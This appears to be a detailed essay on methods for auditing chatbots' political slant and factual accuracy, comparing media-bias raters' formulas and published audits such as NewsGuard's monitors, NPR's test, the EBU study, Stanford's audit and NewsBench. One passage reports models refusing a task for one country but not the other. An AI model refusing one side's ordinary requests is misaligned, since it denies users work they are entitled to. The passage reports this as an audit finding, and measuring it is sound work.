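Auditors can safely delete company names, model names and phrases in which a model refers to itself. They can also turn headings and bullet points into plain paragraphs and standardise the punctuation. Desai and colleagues found that GPT models tend to use curly quotation marks, Gemini mixes curly and straight ones, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. These features are unrelated to politics, and a short script can make the same changes to every answer.

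Telling the models to write in plain text would be simpler, but it could change what they write. In the rerun of the Post's test, an instruction about the essay's title seemed to make the answers more one-sided. Asking for plain text would also do little to hide the source. When Sun and colleagues told four smaller models to avoid formatting, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

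Having another model paraphrase the answers is even riskier, because it could replace the loaded words that raters are supposed to notice. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of how AI search tools rank brands, kept a rewritten page only if its numbers were unchanged, its length was within 15% of the original and a second model found no added or missing facts. A paraphrase that changed "undocumented immigrants" to "illegal immigrants" could pass all three checks.

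Some features that identify a model are part of its slant. According to Desai and colleagues, the models recognised Claude's opinion pieces partly by their charitable treatment of the other side, and GPT's partly by their hedged claims. If an auditor cut the concessions to disguise Claude, raters would see a more one-sided answer than users do. Auditors can straighten curly quotation marks but shouldn't delete any, because scare quotes around a user's words are one of the faults OpenAI looks for. Before removing bold type, they should check whether a model uses it mainly for one side's arguments.

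Refusals have to stay in the audit, but raters don't need to see them. The auditor can count them separately for left-leaning and right-leaning requests, which also shows whether a model refuses one kind more often.

AllSides puts all of an outlet's items on one page, so one revealing headline can give away the source of the rest. Model auditors can avoid this by shuffling the answers from all the models together. But raters will then be less likely to notice that one model always recommends the same party, so the auditor has to look for such patterns after scoring.

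### Checking whether the blinding worked

An auditor can check whether raters recognised the models by asking them to guess which ones they were. The question should come after they have finished scoring, so that it doesn't start them thinking about the source.

Suppose an audit covers six models, with equal numbers of answers from each, and 200 raters each guess which model wrote one answer. Random guesses would be right 16.7% of the time, with a standard error of √(0.167 × 0.833 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points, so anything up to about 22% could be luck. If 30% of the guesses are right, some raters have probably recognised the model. If everyone else guessed at random, the share who recognised it is (0.30 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167), or 16%.

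The equal numbers matter because many raters will guess ChatGPT. If half the answers came from ChatGPT, a rater who always guessed it would be right half the time without recognising anything.

Wrong guesses can also affect the scores. A rater who thinks Grok wrote an answer may score it further right, whoever wrote it. Auditors can test for this by showing the true names to a randomly chosen group of raters. The difference between their scores and the blind raters' scores is the effect of the names. Comparing scores by guess is a worse test, because an answer that sounds right-wing may lead the rater to guess Grok.

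Automated graders need their own check for whether they can identify a disguised source. *The Popular Get More Popular* replaced the names on web pages and then asked four models which real brand each page belonged to. An auditor can do the same with a grader and a sample of disguised answers. If the grader names the right company nearly every time, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for the three largest companies in that study, the audit isn't blind.

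### What blinding can't fix

Raters can often tell which side a text favours without knowing who wrote it. This may explain much of the half-star gap that remained in the 2020 experiment when the names were hidden. Democrats in the blind group rated articles from conservative outlets 0.67 stars lower than articles from liberal ones. Among Republicans the difference was 0.08 stars, which was not statistically significant. A rater who strongly supports gun control will recognise an argument against it without a name on it, so a blind audit still needs a balanced panel.

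The people who choose the material aren't blind either. AllSides' staff know whose homepage they are copying from, which is one reason the three collectors have different politics. When AllSides rated itself, the staff who ran the survey fixed the collection dates in advance and didn't tell the news team that a review was under way.

A model auditor who has used the chatbots for months will have a fair idea which questions make each of them look bad. Fixing the prompt set before running any model prevents the auditor from dropping inconvenient questions later, but the auditor can still start with questions likely to produce the result they want. It would help if people from the left, centre and right wrote the questions, ideally without having tried them on the models.

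## Turning ratings into one score

The same ratings can place a model on the left, in the centre or on the right, depending on how an auditor combines them into a single score. AllSides gives each political group of raters equal weight, Media Bias/Fact Check gives fixed weights to four categories, and Ad Fontes counts extreme content more heavily.

### AllSides: balancing the raters

On its panels, AllSides uses a group-balanced mean, which averages the left, centre and right raters separately and then averages the three results. Suppose that, on the AllSides scale of −6 to +6, six left-leaning raters give an outlet −1, two centrists give it −2 and two right-leaning raters give it −4. The plain mean is (6 × −1 + 2 × −2 + 2 × −4) / 10, or −1.8. The group-balanced mean is (−1 − 2 − 4) / 3, or −2.33. Both count as Lean Left, but the group-balanced mean doesn't depend on how many left-leaning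 raters took part.

The two means are identical when the groups are the same size, as they are on AllSides panels. Balancing matters more in the public surveys. AllSides' first survey on The Bulwark had 49 Left respondents, 80 Lean Left, 111 Center, 119 Lean Right and 22 Right. If each group counts for a fifth of the result, one Right respondent has as much influence as about five Lean Right ones.

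Relying on a small group makes the result slightly less certain. If ratings within each group typically vary by 3 points, the balanced mean of those 381 people has a standard error of about 0.19 points, compared with 0.15 for the plain mean.

Combining surveys with panels is harder because the survey scale is longer. AllSides limits an outlet's overall rating to between −6 and 6, but it seems to have counted The Bulwark's first survey score in full even though that score was outside the range. Shrinking both of the outlet's survey scores by a third, so that the two scales end at the same point, would move its overall rating from −3.91 to −3.01. That is still Left, but only 0.01 points from the line between Left and Lean Left. The line is at −3 on both scales, so it isn't obvious that AllSides should shrink the survey scores.

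In its Editorial Review Survey, AllSides gives full articles more weight than headlines but doesn't specify how much more. Suppose an outlet's 15 headlines average −2.5 and its seven articles average −4. If every item counts equally, the outlet scores −2.98 and is rated Lean Left. If each article counts twice as much as a headline, it scores −3.22 and is rated Left.

### Media Bias/Fact Check: weighting the categories

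With each category scored from −10 to +10, the four weights that Media Bias/Fact Check uses give this formula:

Score = 0.35 × economics + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × news balance + 0.15 × editorials

The site's own example is an outlet that scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news balance and 0 on editorials. The four parts are −0.875, −2.625, −0.75 and 0, for a total of −4.25, which is Left-Center. (The site gives −4.26 because it rounds each part before adding.)

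Opposite positions can cancel out completely. A religious socialist newspaper that wants to nationalise major industries and ban abortion, but reports the news evenly and publishes neutral editorials, might score −7.5 on economics and +7.5 on social values. Its total would be 0, which earns the label Least Biased. A libertarian paper with the opposite views, +7.5 on economics and −7.5 on social values, would also score 0. Both papers get the same score as a news agency with no ideology, even though they disagree with each other on economics and social values.

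Media Bias/Fact Check prints the total beside the label, as in "LEFT (-5.9)" on its page for *The Downballot*, an election newsletter. This is more informative than a label alone, but readers also need the four category scores to see when left and right scores cancel out. A second total that ignores the plus and minus signs would also help. It would be 5.25 for both imaginary newspapers and 0 for the news agency.

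### Ad Fontes: counting extreme content more

The Ad Fontes bias scale, from −42 to +42, is too short for the nine categories in the company's current method because the scale dates from an older method. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021) describes seven categories of 12 points each, which fit the scale exactly and put the middle category between −6 and +6.

Otero and colleagues give extra weight to articles that score more than 6 points from zero for bias, or below 24 on the 64-point reliability scale. The further an article is past either threshold, the more it counts. Suppose an outlet has 12 articles at 0 and three at −20. The plain mean is −4, in the middle category. If the three slanted articles counted triple, the outlet would score (9 × −20) / (12 + 9), or −8.6, which is outside that category.

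The company's reason is that good articles shouldn't make up for bad ones. Otero and colleagues call an outlet "terrible" if a third of its articles are misleading, however accurate the rest are. This argument is convincing for false content but weaker for slant. A newspaper that runs a fierce opinion column beside ten dry reports isn't deceiving anyone if it labels the column as opinion. Otero and colleagues accept that opinion pieces can shift an outlet's overall score, noting that The New York Times skews left and The Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections.

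Ad Fontes picks articles by prominence, so its samples may already favour opinionated pieces. The extra weight then pushes the score further in the same direction.

Giving unreliable articles extra weight can also distort the bias score. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Certified Reliable News Sources*, low-quality and highly biased content pulls an outlet's overall score "down and outward". If an article's poor reliability also increases its weight in the bias average, an outlet that gets facts wrong will look more slanted than an accurate one with the same political lean. Auditors who want to measure slant separately from factual reliability shouldn't use this weighting.

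Auditors can't copy Ad Fontes's weighting exactly because the company keeps the weights secret. Anyone can look up an outlet's article scores on the interactive chart, but those scores don't reveal how the company calculates the overall score. Weighting also doesn't stop left and right scores from cancelling out. An outlet with three articles at −20 and three at +20 still averages zero if all six get the same weight, however large.

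### Language models that average zero

In The Washington Post's test, Grok 4.3's left-only and right-only answers mostly cancel out when combined into one score. The model gave left-only answers to 12 of the 30 questions, right-only answers to 10 and two-sided answers to 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave two left-only answers and 28 two-sided ones. If each left-only answer counts as −1, each right-only answer as +1 and each two-sided answer as 0, both models total −2 and average −0.07.

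The two models are equally balanced by that average, but Grok gave one-sided answers to 73% of the questions and Gemini to 7%. The standard deviation, which measures how far the answers typically fall from the average, is 0.85 for Grok and 0.25 for Gemini. The Decoder notes that Grok leaned left on many subjects but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, so someone who asked only about trans rights would get quite a different impression of it.

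AllSides' "Mixed" label would suit Grok's result. The label is for outlets that deliberately collect different perspectives, and AllSides applies it to its own site, although a blind survey rated the site 0.43, within the Center range. A model auditor could use Mixed for a model that gives one-sided answers in both directions, and reserve Center for one that usually covers both sides.

#### Scores by topic

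Averaging within each topic first makes this kind of cancellation visible. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write pairs of passages, one for and one against a position, on 14 topics in 16 languages. An automated grader checked whether each model had helped the two sides equally. It rated 85.5% of all pairs even-handed, but only 60% to 75% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. Every model did worse on those three topics.

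The topic results were also more dependable than the overall share of even-handed pairs. When Amayuelas and colleagues compared three graders, that share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, but the graders agreed on which topics were worst. An auditor who published only the overall share would be reporting the figure that depends most on the choice of grader.

Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages in several languages, and measured where they fell between that model's arguments for and against. The position shifted with the language, but hardly any of the shift was a constant lean across all topics. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another. Averaging each language over all 14 topics would therefore hide most of the differences between languages.

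#### Scores without a direction

Left-wing and right-wing rants both raise the average on OpenAI's bias score, so opposite slants don't cancel out. The score doesn't show which way a model leans, so auditors also need a signed score.

A score without a direction can still combine different faults. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured how differently seven models treated pairs of countries in political conflicts. Two Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between the main pairs and a set of control pairs, at 2.11 and 1.73 points, partly because models sometimes refused a task, or rejected its premise, for one country but not the other. Leaving out those cases substantially lowered both Qwen models' scores. Refusing to help one side is unfair, but developers would fix it differently from a slanted analysis, so auditors should publish the score both with and without refusals.

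#### Rare extreme answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 990 score 0 and ten score −6, the far left end of the AllSides scale. The mean is −0.06. Even if each extreme answer counted ten times, the score would be only −0.55, which is still rated Center. Yet if 1% of its answers were extreme, a chatbot that answers a million political questions a day would give 10,000 extreme answers daily.

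Reporting that 1% of the answers were extreme is better than searching for a weight that makes them show up in the average. Auditors who want to weight extreme answers should choose the weights before they see any results and publish them. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the weights until a model they dislike looks bad.

### Cut-offs and labels

Most readers will remember a label rather than a number, and a tiny change in the score can change the label. The table shows how far from zero each label begins and ends:

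| Rater | Middle label | Next label | Further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides (scale ends at 6) | Center: under 1 | Lean Left or Lean Right: 1 to 2.99 | Left or Right: 3 to 6 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check (scale ends at 10) | Least Biased: up to 1.9 | Left-Center or Right-Center: 2 to 4.9 | Left or Right: 5 to 7.9; Extreme: 8 to 10 |
| Ad Fontes, 2021 categories (scale ends at 42) | Middle: up to 6 | Skews Left or Right: 6 to 18 | Hyper-Partisan: 18 to 30; Most Extreme: 30 to 42 |

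AllSides' rating of the Associated Press has moved back and forth across one of these lines for five years. *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that the overall rating went from −3.02 to −2.93 in May 2026, which changed the label from Left to Lean Left. That change of 0.09 is tiny compared with the spread of the six ratings since late 2024, from −3.72 to −2.03.

In the panel behind that change, the average contradicted the majority. Four of the six reviewers, the two from the centre and the two from the right, rated the Associated Press Left. The two from the left rated it Lean Left, and the panel's score was −2.98, just inside Lean Left. This happens when the majority's ratings are just past the boundary between the two categories and the minority's are further from it on the other side. For instance, group averages of −3.2, −3.1 and −2.64 would give a score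 of −2.98.

A month later, the New York Post crossed the equivalent threshold on the right when its rating rose from 2.93 to 3.13, according to AllSides' *The New York Post Moves from Lean Right to Right Bias Rating* (2026). Individual reviewers' scores ranged from 2.5 to 4.0. Some reviewers noted that the paper also runs sensational stories that appeal to the left, but most of them decided that these "did not cancel out" its steady hostility to Democrats. A formula that averages separate articles can't make that judgement, as reviewers can when they give an outlet one overall score.

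Cut-offs can also have practical consequences. Ad Fontes Media lets an outlet display a "Reliable News Source" badge if it has a reliability score of at least 36 and a bias score between −12 and 12. A difference of 0.2 points in bias can therefore determine whether an outlet qualifies, although analysts' scores for a single article typically differ by about three points.

An auditor who reports results at only one cut-off can make a language model's slant sound much more or less serious. In the rerun of the Post's test, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, two-thirds of GPT-5.5's 95 answers leaned left, and one in ten was solidly left.

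### One model under three rules

Suppose a balanced panel scores 40 answers from an invented model on a scale from −10 to +10, and the left, centre and right raters all agree:

| Type of request | Answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Economic policy questions | 10 | all +4 |
| Social policy questions | 10 | all +4 |
| News summaries | 10 | all 0 |
| Opinion pieces | 10 | six at 0, four at −10 |

Under the AllSides rule, balancing the groups changes nothing because they agree, and the average of all 40 answers is +1. That converts to +0.6 on a scale that ends at 6, so the model is rated Center.

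To apply Media Bias/Fact Check's rule, an auditor can treat the model's news summaries as an outlet's news stories and its opinion pieces as editorials. The score is 0.35 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × −4 = +2.2, which makes the model Right-Center. The site's separate formula for politicians counts only economics and social values, at 50% each. An auditor might argue that this formula suits a chatbot better, since a chatbot doesn't publish editorials. It would give a score of +4.0, also Right-Center.

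Ad Fontes keeps its weights secret, so applying its rule takes some guesswork. If answers in the outer half of the scale count five times, the four extreme opinion pieces outweigh the 20 mildly right-wing answers. The weighted average is (80 − 200) / (36 + 20), or −2.14, which converts to −9.0 on a scale from −42 to 42. That puts the model in the "Skews Left" category under the 2021 categories. If those answers count only three times, the score is −3.5 and the model is in the middle category. The company's real formula would also give some extra weight to the +4 answers, which makes its result even harder to predict.

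| Rule | Score on the rater's scale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AllSides | +0.6 | Center |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | +2.2 | Right-Center |
| Ad Fontes, extreme answers count five times | −9.0 | Skews Left |
| Ad Fontes, extreme answers count three times | −3.5 | Middle |

The three rules weight the same answers differently, and the arithmetic is correct in each case. The AllSides rule weights every answer equally, Media Bias/Fact Check's gives most of the weight to policy, and the Ad Fontes rule is meant to penalise extreme answers. But a user couldn't learn from any of these labels that the model is mildly right-wing on policy and sometimes writes far-left opinion pieces.

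### What to publish beside the score

Auditors can still publish a single number, since readers will want one and will probably make their own otherwise. The plain average of the answers, with the rater groups balanced, is the easiest rule to explain and check. Auditors need to publish several other figures alongside that number.

Auditors should report each rater group's average alongside the combined score. In the example with ten raters, a reader who sees only −2.33 wouldn't know that the left-leaning raters put the outlet at −1, on the edge of Center, while the right-leaning raters put it at −4, well into Left. Auditors should also show how widely individual ratings vary. AllSides does this for its blind surveys with a box plot, which marks the range of the middle half of the responses.

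Scores for each topic and each type of request should come next. On the AllSides scale, the invented model would score +2.4 on both kinds of policy question, 0 on news summaries and −2.4 on opinion pieces. The same table should include the shares of left-only, right-only and two-sided answers, refusals, and extreme answers. The share of extreme answers is 10% for this model.

The score also needs an uncertainty range, based on the number of different questions. If the hypothetical model's 40 questions were a random sample, a rough 95% range for its score of +0.6 would be −0.2 to +1.4. That range includes both Center and Lean Right, so the auditor should give both labels or none. For the Associated Press, a label such as "on the border between Lean Left and Left" would have been better than one that changes whenever the score moves by a tenth or two, as would the equivalent label on the right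 for the New York Post.

Auditors should release the individual ratings, with the raters' names removed. Anyone who thinks that extreme answers deserve more weight, or that economics deserves less, can then recalculate the score and see whether the result changes.

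## Scoring factual reliability

A model can average zero for slant and still get its facts wrong, so an audit needs a separate score for factual reliability. NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes each publish such a score for news outlets. All three scores also depend on things other than accuracy, such as whether an outlet names its owner or how much opinion it publishes.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

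NewsGuard's analysts pass or fail a site on each of nine criteria. A pass earns all the points for that criterion and a fail earns none. These are the weights as of April 2026:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
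| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

The first five criteria concern credibility and are worth 75 points. The other four concern transparency and are worth 25. A site that scores 100 is labeled "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions", 40 to 59 "Proceed with Caution", and below 40 "Proceed with Maximum Caution".

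A site that makes mistakes can still pass the first criterion if most are minor and it corrects the major ones quickly. It fails if its false content could significantly mislead visitors on important topics.

A site that fails the first two criteria and passes the other seven loses 40 points and scores 60, which makes it "Credible with Exceptions". This could easily happen, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason to fail the second. A site that failed only the first would score 78, or "Generally Credible", even though NewsGuard had found a clear disregard for accuracy.

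If the site with 60 points also failed to name its writers, its score would drop to 55 and its label would change to "Proceed with Caution". A site that publishes falsehoods could therefore keep or lose the word "credible" in its label depending on whether it names its writers. The weights are reasonable for judging an unfamiliar website, since anonymous publishers are hard to hold to account, but the total is a poor measure of how often the site is wrong.

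NewsGuard accepts that pass-fail marking can make its scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

### Media Bias/Fact Check's formula

Media Bias/Fact Check scores four categories from 0 to 10, where 0 is best, and combines them:

Score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In the site's example, an outlet scores 4 for failed fact checks, 6 for sourcing, 7 for transparency and 6 for one-sidedness. The weighted scores are 1.60, 1.50, 1.75 and 0.60, which add up to 5.45. The site labels this total Mixed.

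The fact-check score is mostly a count of uncorrected failures in the past five years, capped at ten. An outlet with ten or more failures but perfect marks for everything else would score 4.0, which is Mostly Factual. An outlet with no failed fact checks could get a worse rating. If it scored 6 for both sourcing and one-sidedness and disclosed nothing about its owners, funding, authors or location, its total would be 4.6, or Mixed.

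The formula also counts some slant, in the one-sidedness category. Only a score of exactly 0 earns the top label, Very High, so an outlet that has never published an error can't get it if it favours one side even slightly.

### Ad Fontes's reliability scale

Ad Fontes rates reliability from 0 to 64. According to Otero and colleagues, fact reporting scores 48 to 64, analysis 32 to 48 and opinion 24 to 32. Content between 16 and 24 probably leaves out an important part of the story, and content below 16 is misleading or false.

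For the veracity part of the score, the analysts check whether each article's claims are true, including implied ones. They consult primary sources and use lateral reading, leaving the article to see what other sources report about the same claim. Because the check must be quick enough for every article and cover claims that fact-checkers can't settle, analysts judge how likely a claim is to be true rather than label it true or false. This suits breaking news, where the evidence may be incomplete when an outlet or a chatbot has to describe the event.

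The overall scale is less suitable for chatbots because it scores the type of writing as well as its accuracy. An accurate opinion column will usually score below a plain news report. If a user asks a chatbot for the case for school vouchers, even an accurate essay would score as opinion. Auditors could use the veracity check without the 64-point scale.

### What carries over to a model's answer

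Three of NewsGuard's criteria work well on individual answers. An auditor can check whether an answer contains false claims, uses sources responsibly, or presents opinions as facts. NewsGuard checks factual statements in opinion pieces but doesn't rate the opinions themselves. An auditor can treat a chatbot's persuasive essay the same way.

Counting links doesn't show whether the cited pages support a model's claims. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on the AI summaries above Google's search results. The research found that the pages cited beside the summaries didn't support about 11% of the summaries' factual claims. A claim can be true even if its link doesn't support it, so auditors should record accuracy and sourcing separately.

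Ownership, bylines and the name of the person in charge describe an institution, so they are little help in judging a particular answer. Advertising labels are worth checking in a chatbot that carries advertisements, but they also have little to do with accuracy. Most answers have no headline, but an auditor could check whether the opening sentence matches the rest.

NewsGuard gives a site full points for certain criteria that don't apply to it. Suppose an auditor did the same for a chatbot on every criterion except those covering false content, responsible presentation and the handling of opinion. The chatbot would start with 47.5 points, enough to avoid the lowest label even if it failed those three.

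An auditor can repeat a question after reliable corrections have appeared elsewhere, instead of looking for a corrections page. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reports that several models misinformed it about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had written about the content and claims.

#### Why counting errors doesn't work

Media Bias/Fact Check's count of failed fact checks is a rough measure of reliability even for outlets. Four failures in five years mean something different for a site with 1,000 articles than for one with 250,000, and fact-checkers pay more attention to popular outlets. The count is useless for chatbots because they answer so many questions. A model that answered a million questions a day and made a serious error in one of every 10,000 answers would reach the maximum of ten failures in under three hours, so the count could not distinguish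 it from a less reliable model.

An auditor needs an error rate with a stated denominator, such as 12 false answers out of 180. The denominator can be answers or individual claims. The auditor also has to describe the questions, because an error rate on breaking news can't be compared with one on school history.

### Tests that start from false claims

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. For each claim, analysts write an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from a malign actor trying to produce misinformation. Some of the malign requests try to get around the chatbot's safeguards. This makes 30 prompts per chatbot. An answer can debunk the claim, avoid judging it (a non-response) or repeat it. Repeating the claim counts as misinformation, even with a caveat.

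In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Non-responses fell from 31% to zero over the same period, so the share of answers that debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. When the chatbots did respond, the share of answers repeating the claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, much less than double.

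Whether the chatbots improved depends on how heavily non-answers count against them. A user who gets no answer can look elsewhere, but may believe a false one. Publishing the shares of correct answers, false answers and non-answers lets readers judge for themselves whether the chatbots improved.

The results also change a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false claim rate of 20%, a month before the 35%. Each round uses ten claims, so a few difficult ones can move the average. Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain because each is based on 30 answers. The Decoder lists August results from 10% for Claude (3 answers) to 57% for Inflection's model (17 answers).

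NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the January 2026 rate for 11 chatbots at "more than 28%". NewsGuard repeated the test in May, but its public summary gives no rate.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells data to AI companies and now promotes its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, by pointing out that other models spread false claims 35% of the time. Some critics also consider the company partisan, so its choice of claims needs to be open to inspection.

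NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a different test in August 2026. Abu-Fadel reports that NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery, and every chatbot identified the false premise.

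The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%, meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the answers marked as failures still gave useful context. The comparison is still useful because a chatbot's error rate is easier to interpret alongside that of the tools people would otherwise use.

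### Tests that start from the news

#### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC on answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers. The journalists used 30 core news questions, according to Radiodays Europe, and assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact.

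EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Pew Research Center's summary of the study adds that 81% had some kind of problem. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which problems are counted, and the 20% figure is the closest to a rate of seriously inaccurate answers.

The Sofia Globe reports that Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The 76% figure includes sourcing problems, so it is not Gemini's rate of false answers.

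#### Stanford's audit

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models that could search the web for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they generated five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The 2,100 questions covered details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

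The models answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are high for questions about events from the previous 24 hours, but the multiple-choice format helped. When Suzgun and colleagues gave the models one day's questions in both formats, accuracy was 86.9% with the answer options and about 71% without them. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is more relevant to ordinary use.

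Most errors came from searching. For 39% of errors, the model failed to find relevant material, and for another 33% it found a source on the same subject with different details. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other services.

One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. A model that answered 10% was marked wrong, though it had accurately reported the figure it found. An answer key drawn from a single article partly measures whether a model agrees with that article. Auditors should check other good sources before calling such an answer false, especially when figures cover different years or groups.

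The researchers also changed one detail in some American and Canadian questions to introduce a false premise. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that the four models in this test had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered questions, Grok 4 gave the correct final answer 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%.

Spotting a false premise in a user's question and answering correctly were separate skills. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but got only 55% of the final answers right. Grok 4 flagged 59% but often found the right facts anyway. An auditor who recorded only the final answers would miss that Grok often left the user's mistake uncorrected.

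#### NewsBench

Forum AI published NewsBench in May 2026. NewsBench tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts on news, politics and everyday consumer subjects, and collected 12,542 answers. A bipartisan group of experts, including former cabinet officials, economists and journalists, defined what makes a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

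About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. On elections the figure was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality check. Three of the models mostly failed it by leaning left, and Grok mostly by leaning right:

| Model | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Direction on election prompts |
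|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left 16 times as often as right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left | 76% right |

The last two columns don't show how often each model failed. A model with 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure has the same ratio as a model with a hundred times as many of each. To compare how slanted the models are, readers need the share of each model's answers that failed in each direction.

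The 86% agreement also leaves room for doubt, because the judges differed from the experts more often than they found an error in ChatGPT's answers. Forum AI would need to publish separate agreement figures for accuracy and neutrality to show how much this matters.

The errors varied greatly in importance. Some answers got a stock price wrong by a few dollars or a market date wrong by a day. Gemini said health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65% to 67% in Arkansas in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%. That mistake would matter far more to someone budgeting for insurance than a slightly wrong stock price, but either one counts as an answer with an error.

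NewsBench also scored sources. About 15% of answers cited at least one foreign outlet under state control, rising to 35% on foreign policy. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. More than 45% of answers cited a commercial source, and on gun regulation both Claude and Grok cited an online ammunition retailer. Claude still had the best average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained errors, so good sources don't guarantee accurate answers.

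### Why the error rates differ so much

The audits asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures:

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Monitor, January 2026 | Ten false claims, each put in three ways | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR test, August 2026 | 30 questions based on foreign propaganda | Not challenging the claim | 7% |
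| Broadcasters' study, October 2025 | 30 core news questions | A major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Stanford audit, February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on that day's news | Choosing the wrong option | 12% |
| Stanford audit, false premises | Questions with one detail changed | A wrong final answer | 30% to 81%, by model |
| NewsBench, May 2026 | 3,136 prompts on news and everyday subjects | Any verifiable factual error | 30% |

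#### Provoked and ordinary questions

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug". Some users have false beliefs and propagandists use chatbots, so the prompts are a good test of how a model responds to such people. But a third of the Monitor's prompts imitate a malign actor, and surely far fewer than a third of real users are trying to produce propaganda.

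Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 10% of answers to innocent questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 65% of answers to malign ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 35%. If 90% of users asked innocent questions, 9% leading ones and 1% malign ones, the rate would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 65, or about 12%. Both averages are correct, but only the second estimates how often users as a whole would see false claims repeated, and only when they ask about claims of this kind. Publishing the three rates separately would let readers apply their own weights.

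Leading questions alone don't explain the Monitor's high rate, since the NPR test also used false premises and found a much lower rate. The age of the claims may partly explain the difference. The Monitor tests claims in the month they are spreading, while some of those in the NPR test were months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found a similar pattern in research that Abu-Fadel describes. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. The two NewsGuard tests also covered different chatbots.

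#### Any error and serious errors

An audit that fails an answer for containing any error will penalise long answers. If each factual claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of containing at least one error. With 20 claims, the chance is about 33%. The longer answer is about three times as likely to fail, although its claims are just as accurate.

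This could help explain why the audits rank the same companies so differently:

| Company's model | False Claims Monitor, August 2025 | Stanford audit | NewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or GPT-5 | 40% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini (3 Flash in the Stanford audit) | 17% | 4% | 25% |

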